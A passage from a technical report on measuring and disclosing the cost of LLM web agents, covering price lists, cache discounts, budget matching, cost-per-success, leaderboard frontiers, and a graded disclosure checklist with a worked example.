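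A new price list can also change which design is cheapest, even if the agents stay the same. In the worked example, the task with a 72% cached share costs $0.136 at Claude Sonnet 4.5 prices and $0.083 at Claude Sonnet 5.5 prices, a drop of 39%. Without caching, the cost falls only 33%, from $0.33 to $0.22. The newer model's larger discount on cache reads favors agents with stable prompts.

The price of a token can depend on the request as well as the model. Anthropic's current rules include these cases:

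- Requests that can wait for an answer cost half as much.
- Fast mode for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 costs twice as much.
- Processing only in the United States costs 10% more on recent models.
- Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token when the prompt is longer than 100,000 tokens, and cached tokens count toward that limit.

The rule for Claude Haiku 5.5 means that total token counts are not always enough to recalculate a bill. Ten calls with 90,000 prompt tokens each are much cheaper than six calls with 150,000, although the total is 900,000 in both cases. For models with such limits, the developer has to keep the token counts for each call.

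A cost report should include the full price list for every model, with its date and any special rates. The list needs the ordinary input price as well as the cached one, which Li and colleagues leave out for PANDO. A reader can then use the prices and token counts to calculate what the same run would cost today or to compare two agents at the same prices.

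## Comparing results at a matched budget

Even when two agents' costs are based on the same price list, one may have a higher success rate only because it used more compute. Researchers can correct for this by matching the budget, which means giving every agent about the same total compute. They can match steps, tokens or dollars, and the choice can change which agent has the higher success rate.

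### Ways to match a budget

| Match | What it hides | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | Tokens per step, and model calls between steps | The website or the user limits the number of actions |
| Equal tokens | Prices, cached share, and the mix of input and output | The agents run on the same model |
| Equal dollars | Later price changes, and compute with no listed price | A buyer is choosing between agents on different models |
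| Full cost-success curve | Little, but it takes more data to draw | Readers have different budgets |

A step budget is the easiest to match, because benchmarks usually come with a step limit. But the amount of work in a step varies. One call to a stored skill can carry out several clicks, so *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) recommends reporting the resources such a call uses internally. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, plots success against steps but warns that each agent's software counts steps and tokens in its own units.

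A comparison at equal token budgets needs a rule for what happens when an agent reaches the limit. *Verifiable Memory* (2026) sets nine budgets from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens per task, covering both the agent's actions and its memory calls, and counts a task as failed if the agent runs out. Agents under the same limit can still use different amounts, so a report should give the tokens each agent actually used. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) gave coding agents the same limit on working memory and counted a pair as matched on a task if the larger agent's median use was at most 1.10 times the smaller one's. None of the ten pairs matched on all eight tasks. A report should also state what the budget leaves out. *COUNTERMEM* (2026), for example, gives each memory method 6 million tokens for running tasks but does not count offline training.

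A cost-success curve shows the success rate at every budget. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) drew such curves without repeating the test for each budget. They ran security agents with a high spending limit and recorded the cost of each solved task. For any lower limit, they counted only the tasks the agent had solved within that limit. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of a set of hacking challenges within $0.80 per challenge and 86.4% within $2.10.

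This shortcut works because the agents did not know their budget. It would not work for a web agent that learns during the test, since a lower limit on early tasks would also change the skills it has for later ones. Such an agent needs a separate run at each budget.

Readers can also start from a success rate and use a curve to find how many attempts and tokens it requires. *FC-SWE* (2026) does this for three versions of a coding agent. To solve at least 50% of the tasks, the original version needed up to five attempts and 8.22 million tokens per task, while the best-trained version needed up to two attempts and 3.15 million.

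### Cost per success

Cost per success is the total cost of all tasks, including failed ones, divided by the number of successful tasks. It equals the average cost per task divided by the success rate.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define it for a single problem:

$$v = \frac{C}{R}$$

Here $C$ is the expected cost of one attempt and $R$ is the probability that it succeeds. If attempts are independent, the first success takes $1/R$ attempts on average, so $v$ is the expected cost of one correct answer. If the agent never succeeds, $v$ is infinite.

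Dividing the cost per attempt by a benchmark's average success rate can underestimate the cost of retrying until every task is done. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and an agent completes one every time and the other 10% of the time, at $1 per attempt. Its average success rate is 55%, so its cost per success is $1.82. Retrying until both tasks are done would cost $1 + $10 = $11 on average, or $5.50 per task. The real cost could be higher, because an agent that misunderstands a task is likely to fail it again.

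An agent can also have a low cost per success while failing most tasks. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved challenge, $0.42, but solved only 9.4% of the challenges because it refused most of the rest. GPT-5.5 cost $1.16 per solved challenge and solved 94.1%. Papers should always report the success rate next to the cost per success.

### Three learning modules against a plain agent

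In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that learn during a benchmark earn back the tokens they use for learning. They compared three published modules:

- *AWM* (Agent Workflow Memory) writes workflows in plain language from earlier tasks and adds the closest one to the agent's prompt.
- *ASI* (Agent Skill Induction) writes small Python programs that the agent can call.
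- *ReasoningBank* stores short lessons from successful and failed tasks and retrieves the most relevant ones.

Agents with a module could take up to 10 steps per task. They were compared with an agent without a module, which could take up to 15 because a developer could use a module's tokens for more steps instead. Each agent attempted 655 WebArena tasks in four domains (the shop, the shop's administration pages, the forum and the code-hosting site), with three models and three runs per model.

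| Model | Agent | Success rate | Tokens per task | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Plain | 44.8% | 73,600 | 164,000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | AWM | 39.3% | 99,300 | 252,000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | ASI | 41.0% | 107,300 | 262,000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | ReasoningBank | 39.3% | 82,600 | 210,000 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Plain | 32.7% | 90,200 | 276,000 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | AWM | 27.0% | 88,500 | 328,000 |
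| GPT-5.4-mini | ASI | 29.0% | 99,800 | 344,000 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | ReasoningBank | 24.6% | 81,000 | 330,000 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | Plain | 42.1% | 95,500 | 227,000 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | AWM | 38.0% | 115,000 | 303,000 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | ASI | 40.2% | 125,800 | 313,000 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | ReasoningBank | 37.0% | 101,900 | 275,000 |

The plain agent had the highest success rate and the fewest tokens per success with every model. With GPT-5.4-mini, ReasoningBank used 10% fewer tokens per task than the plain agent but 19% more per success, because it completed far fewer tasks. ReasoningBank would have looked like the most efficient of the four if only tokens per task had been reported.

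The result was closer on WorkArena-L1, a benchmark of office tasks that Hajimiri and colleagues ran with Qwen 3.6-27B. The plain agent and ReasoningBank each succeeded in 55.6% of attempts, and AWM succeeded in 53.5% with fewer tokens than either. AWM used about 192,000 tokens per success and the plain agent about 197,000, but that difference is too small to mean much with 99 attempts per agent.

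#### The double cost of a module

A module uses tokens by making its own model calls, for example to write a workflow, and by adding text to the agent's prompt, which the model reads at every step. The table shows these two uses separately for Gemini 3 Flash, averaged over all 655 tasks. It also includes the plain agent for comparison, with the same 10-step limit as the others.

| Agent, up to 10 steps | The agent's own calls | The module's calls |
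|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72,700 | 0 |
| AWM | 93,400 | 6,000 |
| ASI | 88,000 | 19,200 |
| ReasoningBank | 61,400 | 21,200 |

AWM uses about 26,700 more tokens per task than the plain agent, but fewer than a quarter of those extra tokens are in the module's own calls. The rest count as execution in the cost identity. A developer who reported only the module's calls would leave out most of the added cost, and using a cheaper model for those calls would save little.

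Hajimiri and colleagues say all three methods have this double cost, but their figures do not show it for ReasoningBank, whose agent used fewer tokens in its own calls than the plain agent did. ReasoningBank ran in separate software with different prompts, so other differences may have offset the effect of its longer prompts.

Runs that use the same number of tokens can also differ in price. ReasoningBank produced about three times as many output tokens as the 15-step plain agent, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. But a provider may serve much of the repeated module text from its cache, which would lower the price. Hajimiri and colleagues report neither prices nor the share of tokens that were cached, so the gap in dollars could be larger or smaller than the gap in tokens.

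#### How closely the budgets matched

Hajimiri and colleagues matched budgets only approximately. They chose a simple limit of 15 steps for all domains because token use varies by task and the three modules did not share a single total to match. If matched agents must be within a factor of 1.10 in token use, only two of the nine comparisons in the main table qualify: AWM with GPT-5.4-mini and ReasoningBank with Qwen. The plain agent led by more than 5 points in both.

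In six of the other seven, the plain agent used fewer tokens, so the mismatch put it at a disadvantage. The exception is ReasoningBank with GPT-5.4-mini, where the plain agent used 11% more tokens but also completed 8.1 percentage points more tasks. It used about 114,000 extra tokens per additional success, well below either agent's average number of tokens per success.

The plain agent had another advantage. Web pages often repeat text in the outline that the agent reads, for example when a button called "Add to Cart" contains a separate text element with the same words. A simple program removed such duplicates for the plain agent but not for the others. Hajimiri and colleagues also tested the two changes separately. These are the averages for Gemini 3 Flash:

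| Plain agent | Success rate | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 41.4% | 72,700 |
| 10 steps, duplicates removed | 42.6% | 63,900 |
| 15 steps | 45.4% | 82,700 |
| 15 steps, duplicates removed | 44.8% | 73,600 |

At 15 steps, removing duplicates saved tokens but did not raise the success rate, so the plain agent's lead came from the additional steps. Without duplicate removal, the plain agent used almost exactly as many tokens as ReasoningBank (82,700 versus 82,600) and completed 45.4% of the tasks, compared with 39.3% for ReasoningBank. This is the closest match in the study, although the two agents also differed in software and temperature setting.

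In a test on the shop, removing duplicates for the modules as well did not close the gap. The closest result was ASI with Qwen, which completed 45.8% of tasks, compared with 46.0% for the plain agent, and used 30% more tokens.

The first row of the table helps show the total effect of a module, meaning what happens when a developer turns it on. Zhang distinguishes this from the module's effect under a fixed budget, because a module could raise the success rate and still be a poor use of tokens. With Gemini 3 Flash, however, the plain agent completed 41.4% of the tasks with the same 10 steps as the others, slightly more than the agent with the best module. The modules had no clear benefit on average, even before accounting for the tokens they used.

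Raising the limits did not change the comparison much. On three domains with Qwen, the plain agent with 20 steps completed 48.6% of tasks using 106,200 tokens per task, and ASI with 15 steps completed 47.4% using 145,600.

#### Differences between runs

An agent can complete a task in one run and fail it in the next, even with identical settings. With Gemini 3 Flash, the plain agent completed 47.8% of the shopping tasks on average. It completed 54.0% in at least one of three runs but only 42.3% in all three, so it completed about 22 of the 187 tasks in some runs but not others.

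These differences can decide a comparison. In the first run with Qwen, the plain agent and ASI each completed 277 of the 655 tasks. In the next two runs, the plain agent completed 277 and 274, while ASI completed 260 and 252. A paper with only the first run would have reported a tie. With Gemini 3 Flash, the plain agent's worst run (44.1%) was better than the best run of any module (41.7%).

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on a larger scale. They ran six combinations of coding model and scaffold at two temperature settings, ten times each, on 500 software-repair tasks. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, did not remove the variation.

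They recommend choosing the number of runs based on the size of the difference a researcher wants to detect. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a typical value in their data, a researcher needs roughly nine runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, and about four runs for a difference of 3 points. Each run adds to the cost, so a developer with a small budget may be unable to show that a small improvement is real.

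If the evidence for a difference falls short of the standard set before the experiment, the report should call the result inconclusive. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) compares a group of agents with a single agent on 40 tax cases. The single agent scored 6.5 points lower, even with a larger token budget. The paper does not attribute the group's lead to the number of agents, because the evidence did not meet the standard it had set in advance. It also does not claim that the two designs perform equally well.

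#### Where modules may still pay

Hajimiri and colleagues limit their conclusion to the benchmarks they tested. Most of the tasks are self-contained, so an agent seldom needs something it learned many tasks earlier. Modules may do better where later tasks depend on earlier ones, where the tasks are more alike, or where the agent is used for longer. The largest domain had only 187 tasks, while the token use of PANDO, which they did not test, was still falling after 600 tasks.

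Some of the modules' problems may also be fixable. On the shopping tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, about half of AWM's new workflows came from tasks the agent had failed, because the model that checked its work had accepted the failed attempts. One of ASI's programs filled in every refund form with the complaint that the product had broken after three days. Better checking would help, but it would also use more tokens.

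Comparing modules only with each other can hide how little they add. *FlexA-Mem* (2026) counts the tokens for building a memory as part of the budget. On 147 tasks in simulated apps, its method beat the best rival memory by 12.2% at the smaller of two budgets, but it did not differ significantly from an agent that kept its full history.

Hajimiri and colleagues point out that tools built before the test need different accounting. One way to match the budget is to divide the discovery tokens by the number of tasks and give the plain agent that many extra tokens per task. Li and colleagues counted 16.3 million tokens for WALT's discovery phase. Spread over 910 tasks, that is about 17,900 tokens per task, enough for two more steps at the 8,793 tokens per call that Hwang and colleagues measured. Over 100 tasks, it is 163,000 tokens per task, or about 18 more steps. The same tools are therefore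 compared with a much stronger plain agent when the test has fewer tasks.

### The cost-success frontier

Matching budgets is impractical when a leaderboard has dozens of agents with very different costs. The alternative is to plot each agent's cost and success rate and look for the cost-success frontier. An agent is off this frontier, and a poor choice at the measured prices, if another agent is cheaper and at least as successful, or more successful at no higher cost.

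Two agents on a frontier can suit different users. *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026) compares OdoBot and Agent-E on 45 tasks in a university learning platform. OdoBot completed 76.4% with about 20,000 tokens per task, and Agent-E completed 85.3% with 35,200. Agent-E therefore used about 170,000 extra tokens for each additional success, far more than its average of 41,000 per success. Whether the additional successes justify the extra tokens depends on how much a failure matters to the user.

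#### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The best-known frontier for agents comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) evaluated nine models on nine benchmarks, using shared software that logged every model call. The 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000.

Higher spending often did not help. The most expensive model was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. In 21 of 36 comparisons, telling a model to reason for longer did not raise its accuracy. The frontier also depended on the unit of cost. Claude Opus 4.1 was on it in three of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues measured tokens, but in only one when they measured dollars.

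HAL's most expensive benchmark was Online Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks. The table shows five of the 22 results on HAL's *Online Mind2Web* page and adds the cost per success. SeeAct and Browser-Use are scaffolds.

| Agent | Success rate | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.67% | $5.03 | $0.06 |
| Browser-Use, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.00% | $8.83 | $0.10 |
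| o4-mini, low reasoning effort | 31.67% | $162.36 | $1.71 |
| SeeAct, GPT-5 | 42.33% | $171.07 | $1.35 |
| Browser-Use, Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.00% | $1,577.26 | $13.14 |

Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use is off the frontier, since GPT-5 in SeeAct completed more tasks for about a ninth of the cost. The cheapest agent had the lowest cost per success but failed almost three quarters of the tasks. GPT-5 in SeeAct completed 40 more tasks than Gemini 2.0 Flash in Browser-Use and cost $162 more, or about $4 per additional task.

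No agent in the table beats o4-mini on both cost and success, but HAL does not mark o4-mini as part of the frontier because it uses a stricter rule, which assumes that users can split tasks between agents. Sending about 95% of the tasks to GPT-5 and the rest to Gemini 2.0 Flash in Browser-Use would cost the same as using o4-mini, with an expected success rate of 41.6% instead of 31.67%. A developer who publishes a frontier should state which rule it follows.

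Higher cost did not mean higher success on HAL's other web benchmarks either. According to Princeton University's *HAL* home page, the top agent on AssistantBench scored 38.8% for $15.15, while the runner-up scored 35.2% for $41.69. On GAIA, which combines web searches with reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 74.5% for $178.20 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 68.5% for $562.24.

#### Reading HAL's costs today

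HAL has stopped adding new models while its team works on measuring reliability. The newest models in the web results above are from September 2025, so the results don't show how current agents perform.

The *Online Mind2Web* page also notes that its costs ignore cache discounts, which makes them cache-neutral.

HAL's software counted some model calls twice, according to a notice from October 5, 2026. Costs and token counts are exactly double what they should be for the affected models and correct for the rest, but the notice does not list which models are affected, and the team has not yet recalculated the figures. The ninefold cost gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 could therefore be as small as 4.6 times or as large as 18 times, though GPT-5 is cheaper in every case. The comparison between the two Gemini 2.0 Flash agents is less certain. If only the Browser-Use figure is doubled, its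 true cost is about $4.42, and SeeAct, at $5.03, drops off the frontier.

*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) recalculated HAL's costs from its logs. Half of the 333 published costs were at or below the recalculated figure, but the worst was 11.7 times too high, apparently because HAL had counted cached tokens twice. Sixteen runs with OpenAI's o3 were listed at five times what they would cost at current prices, because HAL had used a price from before OpenAI cut it by 80%.

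Srinivasan and Menzies also tested whether each step along the frontier, from one agent to the next more expensive one, gave a statistically significant gain in accuracy. In 27 of 35 steps across seven benchmarks, it did not, mainly because the benchmarks are small. The test uses only tasks where two agents disagree, and it requires at least six of these for a significant result, even if all of them favor the same agent. On AssistantBench, which has 33 tasks, six tasks amount to a gap of 18 percentage points, more than the difference between the best and worst agents.

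Online Mind2Web was not among the seven, but the same test gives some idea of how far to trust its results. GPT-5 in SeeAct completed seven more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use. That difference is significant only if Claude Sonnet 4 completed at most one task that GPT-5 failed, which is unlikely for such different agents. The 40-task gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in Browser-Use is significant however their successes overlap. A buyer can be fairly confident that GPT-5 completes more tasks than the $9 Gemini agent, but the reason to choose it over Claude Sonnet 4 is its price.

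### When a cost term is missing

Many published results omit a cost that nobody can determine afterward. Readers may still be able to use the comparison if they calculate how large the missing cost would have to be to reverse the ranking.

Suppose agent A costs $0.30 per task and does not report its discovery cost, while agent B costs $0.45 with everything included. On a test with 300 tasks, A appears to save $0.15 × 300 = $45. It is cheaper only if its discovery cost is below $45. In general, the limit is

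$$D^{*} = N\,(c_B - c_A)$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the reported costs per task. The same method works for other omissions:

| What A's $0.30 leaves out | A is cheaper only if |
|---|---|
| Discovery | It cost less than $45 in total |
| Verification or induction | It costs less than $0.15 per task |
| Repeated rollouts | A makes fewer than 1.5 rollouts per task |
| Several of these | Together they add less than $0.15 per task |

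The next step is to estimate whether the missing cost is above or below the limit. WALT's discovery cost was between $36 and $74 before write charges. If A prepares in a similar way, its cost could fall on either side of a $45 limit, and the report should say that the cheaper agent is unknown. A limit of $500 would favor A, and a limit of $5 would favor B.

The limit changes if the agents also differ in success rate. If A completes 50% of the tasks and B completes 60%, B costs $0.75 per success. For A to cost less per success than B, its total cost for 150 successes must stay below $112.50. A has already cost $90, so its discovery cost must be below $22.50.

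Omitting the cache discount has the opposite effect and makes an agent look too expensive. Suppose B's $0.45 is a cache-neutral cost, 90% of it is for input, and cache reads cost a tenth of the ordinary price. Ignoring write charges, B is cheaper than A if more than about 41% of its input is read from the cache. Many of the web agents Li and colleagues measured were above that share.

Sometimes it is clear which system is cheaper without estimating the missing costs. Li and colleagues put WALT's cost at $0.593 per task without discovery, and PANDO cost $0.128 in their 300-task test. Including discovery would only widen that gap. PANDO's cost may leave out charges for writing to the cache, but these would have to add $0.465 per task, more than three times its entire reported cost, to reverse the order. A 25% premium on uncached input is far too small to do that.

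In other cases, which agent is cheaper depends on the number of tasks. Compared with a hypothetical agent that costs $0.70 per task, WALT would save $97 over 910 tasks and $32 over 300, before counting discovery. Discovery cost between $36 and $74, so anywhere in that range WALT would be cheaper overall on the longer test and more expensive on the shorter one.

If the reported totals for both agents omit some costs, A is still cheaper unless its missing costs exceed B's by $45 or more. A reader who knows neither amount usually cannot tell whether they do.

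The same approach can test whether a ranking depends on the choice of tasks. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, calculates how far the mix of tasks would have to shift before the leading agent lost its lead. An agent that is ahead in every category would keep its lead under any mix. With all three models, the plain agent of Hajimiri and colleagues had the highest average success rate in every WebArena domain, apart from a tie with AWM on the forum, so a different mix of the four domains could not have put a module ahead. Its token advantage was less uniform. On the code-hosting site with Gemini 3 Flash, ReasoningBank used 7% fewer tokens per task than the plain agent, but more per success.

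## Which terms to disclose: the proposals and a worked audit

If papers disclosed every cost term, readers would not have to work out how large a missing one could be. Several research groups proposed reporting rules in 2026, but none of the proposals covers all four terms of the cost identity.

### What the proposals include

Li and colleagues end their paper on PANDO by proposing five numbers to report alongside the success rate: raw tokens, cached-token share, hidden discovery spending, latency, and tokens per successful task. Theirs is the only proposal that names discovery or cached tokens. It omits dollar cost and does not separate tokens used for verification or induction from other tokens.

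*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) proposes a schema with five fields: the benchmark, the scaffold and its environment, the model settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. The settings include the number of attempts per task. The cost field covers input tokens, output tokens, tool calls, time, and dollars at a stated rate, but the schema has no field for discovery or cached tokens. The scoring is also lenient, since a paper gets full marks for cost if it reports token counts, a dollar amount, or the time. A developer could leave out all the tool building behind an agent like WALT and still get full marks for cost.

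Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, define cost more broadly. They add up the cost of model use, tool calls, running the environment and verification, then calculate the average cost per attempt and per verified success. They also want the price list, hardware and evaluation date reported. They do not mention preparation, and "verification" could mean either the agent's own checks or the benchmark's scoring.

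Dong and colleagues prefer dollars because token counts are not comparable across models or providers. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 150-fold difference. But prices change, so a report needs token counts as well.

*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) revises a benchmark that uses live websites. Its minimum report includes the success rate, the completion time and a video or full set of screenshots, but not token counts or dollar costs. Completion time is useful because an outsider can measure it for a finished product. The team measured it for OpenAI's Operator, which took between 29 and 1,370 seconds per task. Testers may repeat a task after an outage or a blocked page, but not after a bug in the agent, so a developer cannot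 get a second attempt by blaming the software.

NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has authors complete a checklist. Under the compute item in the 2025 version, they state the hardware, memory and running time for each experiment, estimate the total compute, and disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments. That last disclosure could reveal compute used for discovery and tuning, but the item has no entry for tokens bought from a provider.

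| | Li and colleagues | Moghadasi and Ghaderi | Dong and colleagues | Akkil and colleagues | NeurIPS (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Total | Input and output | No | No | No |
| Cached-token share | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Discovery | Yes | No | No | No | Only within project total |
| Attempts | No | Yes | Yes | Retry rules | No |
| Agent's own verification | No | No | Unclear | No | No |
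| Induction | No | No | No | No | No |
| Tool calls | No | Number | Cost | No | No |
| Environment runtime | No | No | Cost | No | No |
| Time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dollars with a price source | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cost per success | In tokens | No | In dollars | No | No |

Time is the only item on all five lists, but an agent can be slow because the website is slow rather than because the agent does a lot of computing. None of the lists includes induction.

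### Guidance from official bodies

Official guidance covers how to run an evaluation in more detail than how to report its cost. The most complete document is NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a network of nine countries and the European Union. It lists cost control as a design principle but does not require evaluators to publish what a run cost. It also excludes agent evaluations from its scope, while noting that many of its practices apply to them.

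Three of those practices are useful for cost reports. Evaluators should report the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much text a model generates before it answers, and keep a record of the settings they tried and discarded. They should also tag each log as a debugging, development or final run, so that the cost of tuning can be separated from the cost of the published result.

For agents, NAAIMES refers evaluators to a draft from the US standards agency NIST, among other sources. NIST announced the draft in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, as voluntary guidance for evaluating language models and agent systems. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2*, a response to the draft, praises its coverage of limits on an agent's tokens, time and cost, though publishing those limits does not replace reporting what the agent actually used.

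Limits can change scores considerably. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software-engineering tasks by about 25%.

### A graded disclosure list

The list below grades each item by whether omitting it could reverse the ranking of two agents on success or cost, because a long list that treats every item as equally important is easy to ignore. The first group applies to every agent.

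| Always required | How leaving it out could reverse a ranking |
|---|---|
| Success rate, number of tasks, and versions of the benchmark and evaluator | Correcting wrongly rejected runs raised one agent's WebArena-Lite score by 5 to 8 points, more than the 4.3 points between PANDO and SGV. |
| Model and reasoning setting for each role | On 300 tasks, PANDO completed 54.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 as planner and 50.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. SGV completed 53.4%. |
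| Tokens by class and model, including cached input | A GPT-5.2 agent that reads screenshots uses 290,000 tokens per task and one that reads text uses 132,000, but the first costs $0.318 and the second $0.328. |
| Dollar cost with a dated price list | The same number of tokens can cost over 100 times as much on one model as on another. |
| Limits and attempts per task | An agent with ten attempts can outscore a better agent with one. |
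| An entry for every term in the next table, even if it is "none" or "not measured" | Readers may take a blank for zero. |

The figures for PANDO, SGV and the two GPT-5.2 agents come from Li and colleagues. The gaps in the 300-task test are small enough to be due to chance, but a reader who did not know which planner PANDO used could not consider whether the model explained the agents' ranking.

The second group applies only to agents that use the method in question.

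| Required if the agent uses it | What to report | How leaving it out could reverse a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | One-time total, model and websites covered | It adds 8% to WALT's cost per task on 910 tasks and 246% on 30. |
| Several rollouts | All attempts, the selection rule and its tokens | Agent S3's ten rollouts cost at least ten times as much as one. |
| Verification | Checking calls, separate from the work that follows a rejection | SGV uses 2.2 times the tokens of the same agent without it. |
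| Induction | Tokens for creating skills, task order, starting library and results by block | PANDO trails SGV by 0.7 points over the first 100 tasks but leads by 4.3 points over all 910. |
| Hand-written rules and tuning | Number, source, websites and any compute; whether test tasks were involved | PANDO's starting rules and routines raised its success rate by 9.5 points. |
| Paid tools and environments | Fees for search services, rented browsers and machines | A fee of $0.10 per task would more than double PANDO's reported cost. |
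| Self-hosted models | Hardware, processor-hours and an assumed rental price | A model without a listed price can look free. |

The third group is useful, but leaving it out cannot reverse a ranking on success or cost:

- *Time per task.* Developers who claim that an agent is fast should treat this as required. PANDO takes 240 seconds per task, for example, while one of the GPT-5.2 agents takes 181.5 seconds but completes far fewer tasks.
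- *Energy.* As Li, Gunawardena and Li point out, token counts and time are always available for a cloud model, but outsiders can only estimate the energy use of a closed one. Requiring a measurement would exclude most web agents. Developers who run models on their own hardware can measure it.
- *Cost per success.* Readers can calculate this from the total cost and the number of successes, so it is a convenience once the required items are there.
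- *Results at several budgets.* AISI found that the cost per success falls and then rises as the token limit grows, because the later tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. A single result does not show whether a lower limit would have been a better choice.
- *Recordings and causes of failure.* These help readers check the evaluator. Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 10.7% had in fact succeeded. Screenshots mattered for the review, since one of their two judge models found 14 such errors with them and only 8 without.
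- *Evaluation cost.* This belongs outside the agent's total but helps anyone who wants to repeat the test.

### A filled-in example

Suppose an agent completes 150 of 300 tasks on three websites. It builds tools before the test, attempts each task once and checks its work with a second call to the same model. The model is priced like Claude Sonnet 4.5, with five-minute cache writes. Token counts are in millions and cover the whole benchmark.

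| Term | Uncached input | Cache write | Cache read | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.4 | $18.30 |
| Execution | 3.0 | 6.0 | 21.0 | 0.6 | $46.80 |
| Verification | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | $13.65 |
| Induction | none | none | none | none | none |
| Total | 6.0 | 9.0 | 30.0 | 1.2 | $78.75 |

The rest of the report fits in a short table:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
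| Result | 150 of 300 tasks (50.0%), one run, evaluator version 2.1 |
| Model | One model for all roles, default reasoning setting |
| Price list | Provider's standard prices on December 1, 2026 |
| Limits | 30 steps per attempt, no token limit |
| Attempts | One per task, plus 12 restarts after agent crashes (included in execution) |
| Hand-written rules | Five, for the checkout pages of one shop |
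| Tuning | Two earlier runs on 100 of the test tasks, $40 (not in the total) |
| Paid tools | None |
| Website hosting | Not measured |
| Cost | $0.263 per task, $0.525 per success |
| Tokens | 154,000 per task, 308,000 per success |
| Cached-token share | 66.7% |
| Cache-neutral cost | $0.51 per task |

Suppose a rival agent has the same success rate, needs no preparation and costs $0.24 per task. The rival is cheaper on this test. If the first agent's developer left out the cost of discovery, the first agent would appear to cost $0.202 per task and would wrongly rank ahead. Because the table lists discovery separately, readers can also see that the ranking depends on the number of tasks. On 1,000 similar tasks, the first agent would cost about $0.22 per task, which is less than the rival.

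#### The log behind it

Most of these figures can come from one log with a row for every model call. PANDO's log is a good starting point. Its 18 fields include the task, the model, the time taken and separate counts for prompt, cached, output and reasoning tokens. The example needs a few more fields, such as the phase of the work and the number of tokens written to the cache.

| Log fields | Purpose |
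|---|---|
| `run_id`, `run_purpose` | Separate the final run from debugging and tuning |
| `task_id`, `attempt`, `restart_reason` | Count rollouts and assign the cost of crashes |
| `phase`, `component` | Assign each call to discovery, execution, verification, induction or evaluation |
| `model`, `provider`, `price_list` | Find the right price |
| `uncached_input`, `cache_write`, `cache_read`, `output`, `reasoning` | Calculate the cost |
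| `start_time`, `duration` | Measure time and show gaps in which a cache could expire |
| `evaluator_version`, `verdict` | Count successes |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Select the final run and the discovery work that produced its tools. Leave out rows whose phase is evaluation.
2. Multiply each token count by its price and add up the results for each call, counting reasoning tokens only once.
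3. Add up the calls in each phase to get the four cost terms.
4. Divide the total by the number of tasks for the cost per task, and by the number of successes for the cost per success.

For example, a call with 2,000 uncached tokens, 6,000 tokens written to the cache, 70,000 read from it and 300 output tokens costs $0.006 + $0.0225 + $0.021 + $0.0045 = $0.054. Each row has exactly one phase, so no call is counted as both execution and verification. Fees for tools, machines and people's work need separate records because they do not come from model calls.

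### Applying the list to PANDO

PANDO is a good test of the list because Li and colleagues disclose more than most developers and criticize others for hidden costs. They report that PANDO completed 58.3% of the 910 VisualWebArena tasks, at an average of 115,000 tokens and $0.085 per task. The $0.128 they list elsewhere is for a version without the blacklist or the merging of similar routines.

| Item | What Li and colleagues report | Assessment |
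|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 58.3% of 910 tasks | Disclosed, but the stated uncertainty is too small |
| Models | Claude Opus 4.6 plans and checks, GPT-5.2 acts | Disclosed, but some rivals' models conflict between tables |
| Tokens | 115,000 per task, logged by call | No published split into input and output |
| Cached-token share | 72.4% | Disclosed, but without cache writes |
| Dollar cost | $0.085 per task | Ordinary input prices missing |
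| Limits and attempts | 50 steps, one attempt | Disclosed |
| Discovery | No offline cost | Preparation not measured |
| Verification | Checking calls logged separately | Disclosed |
| Induction | Library changes logged | No separate token count for learning |
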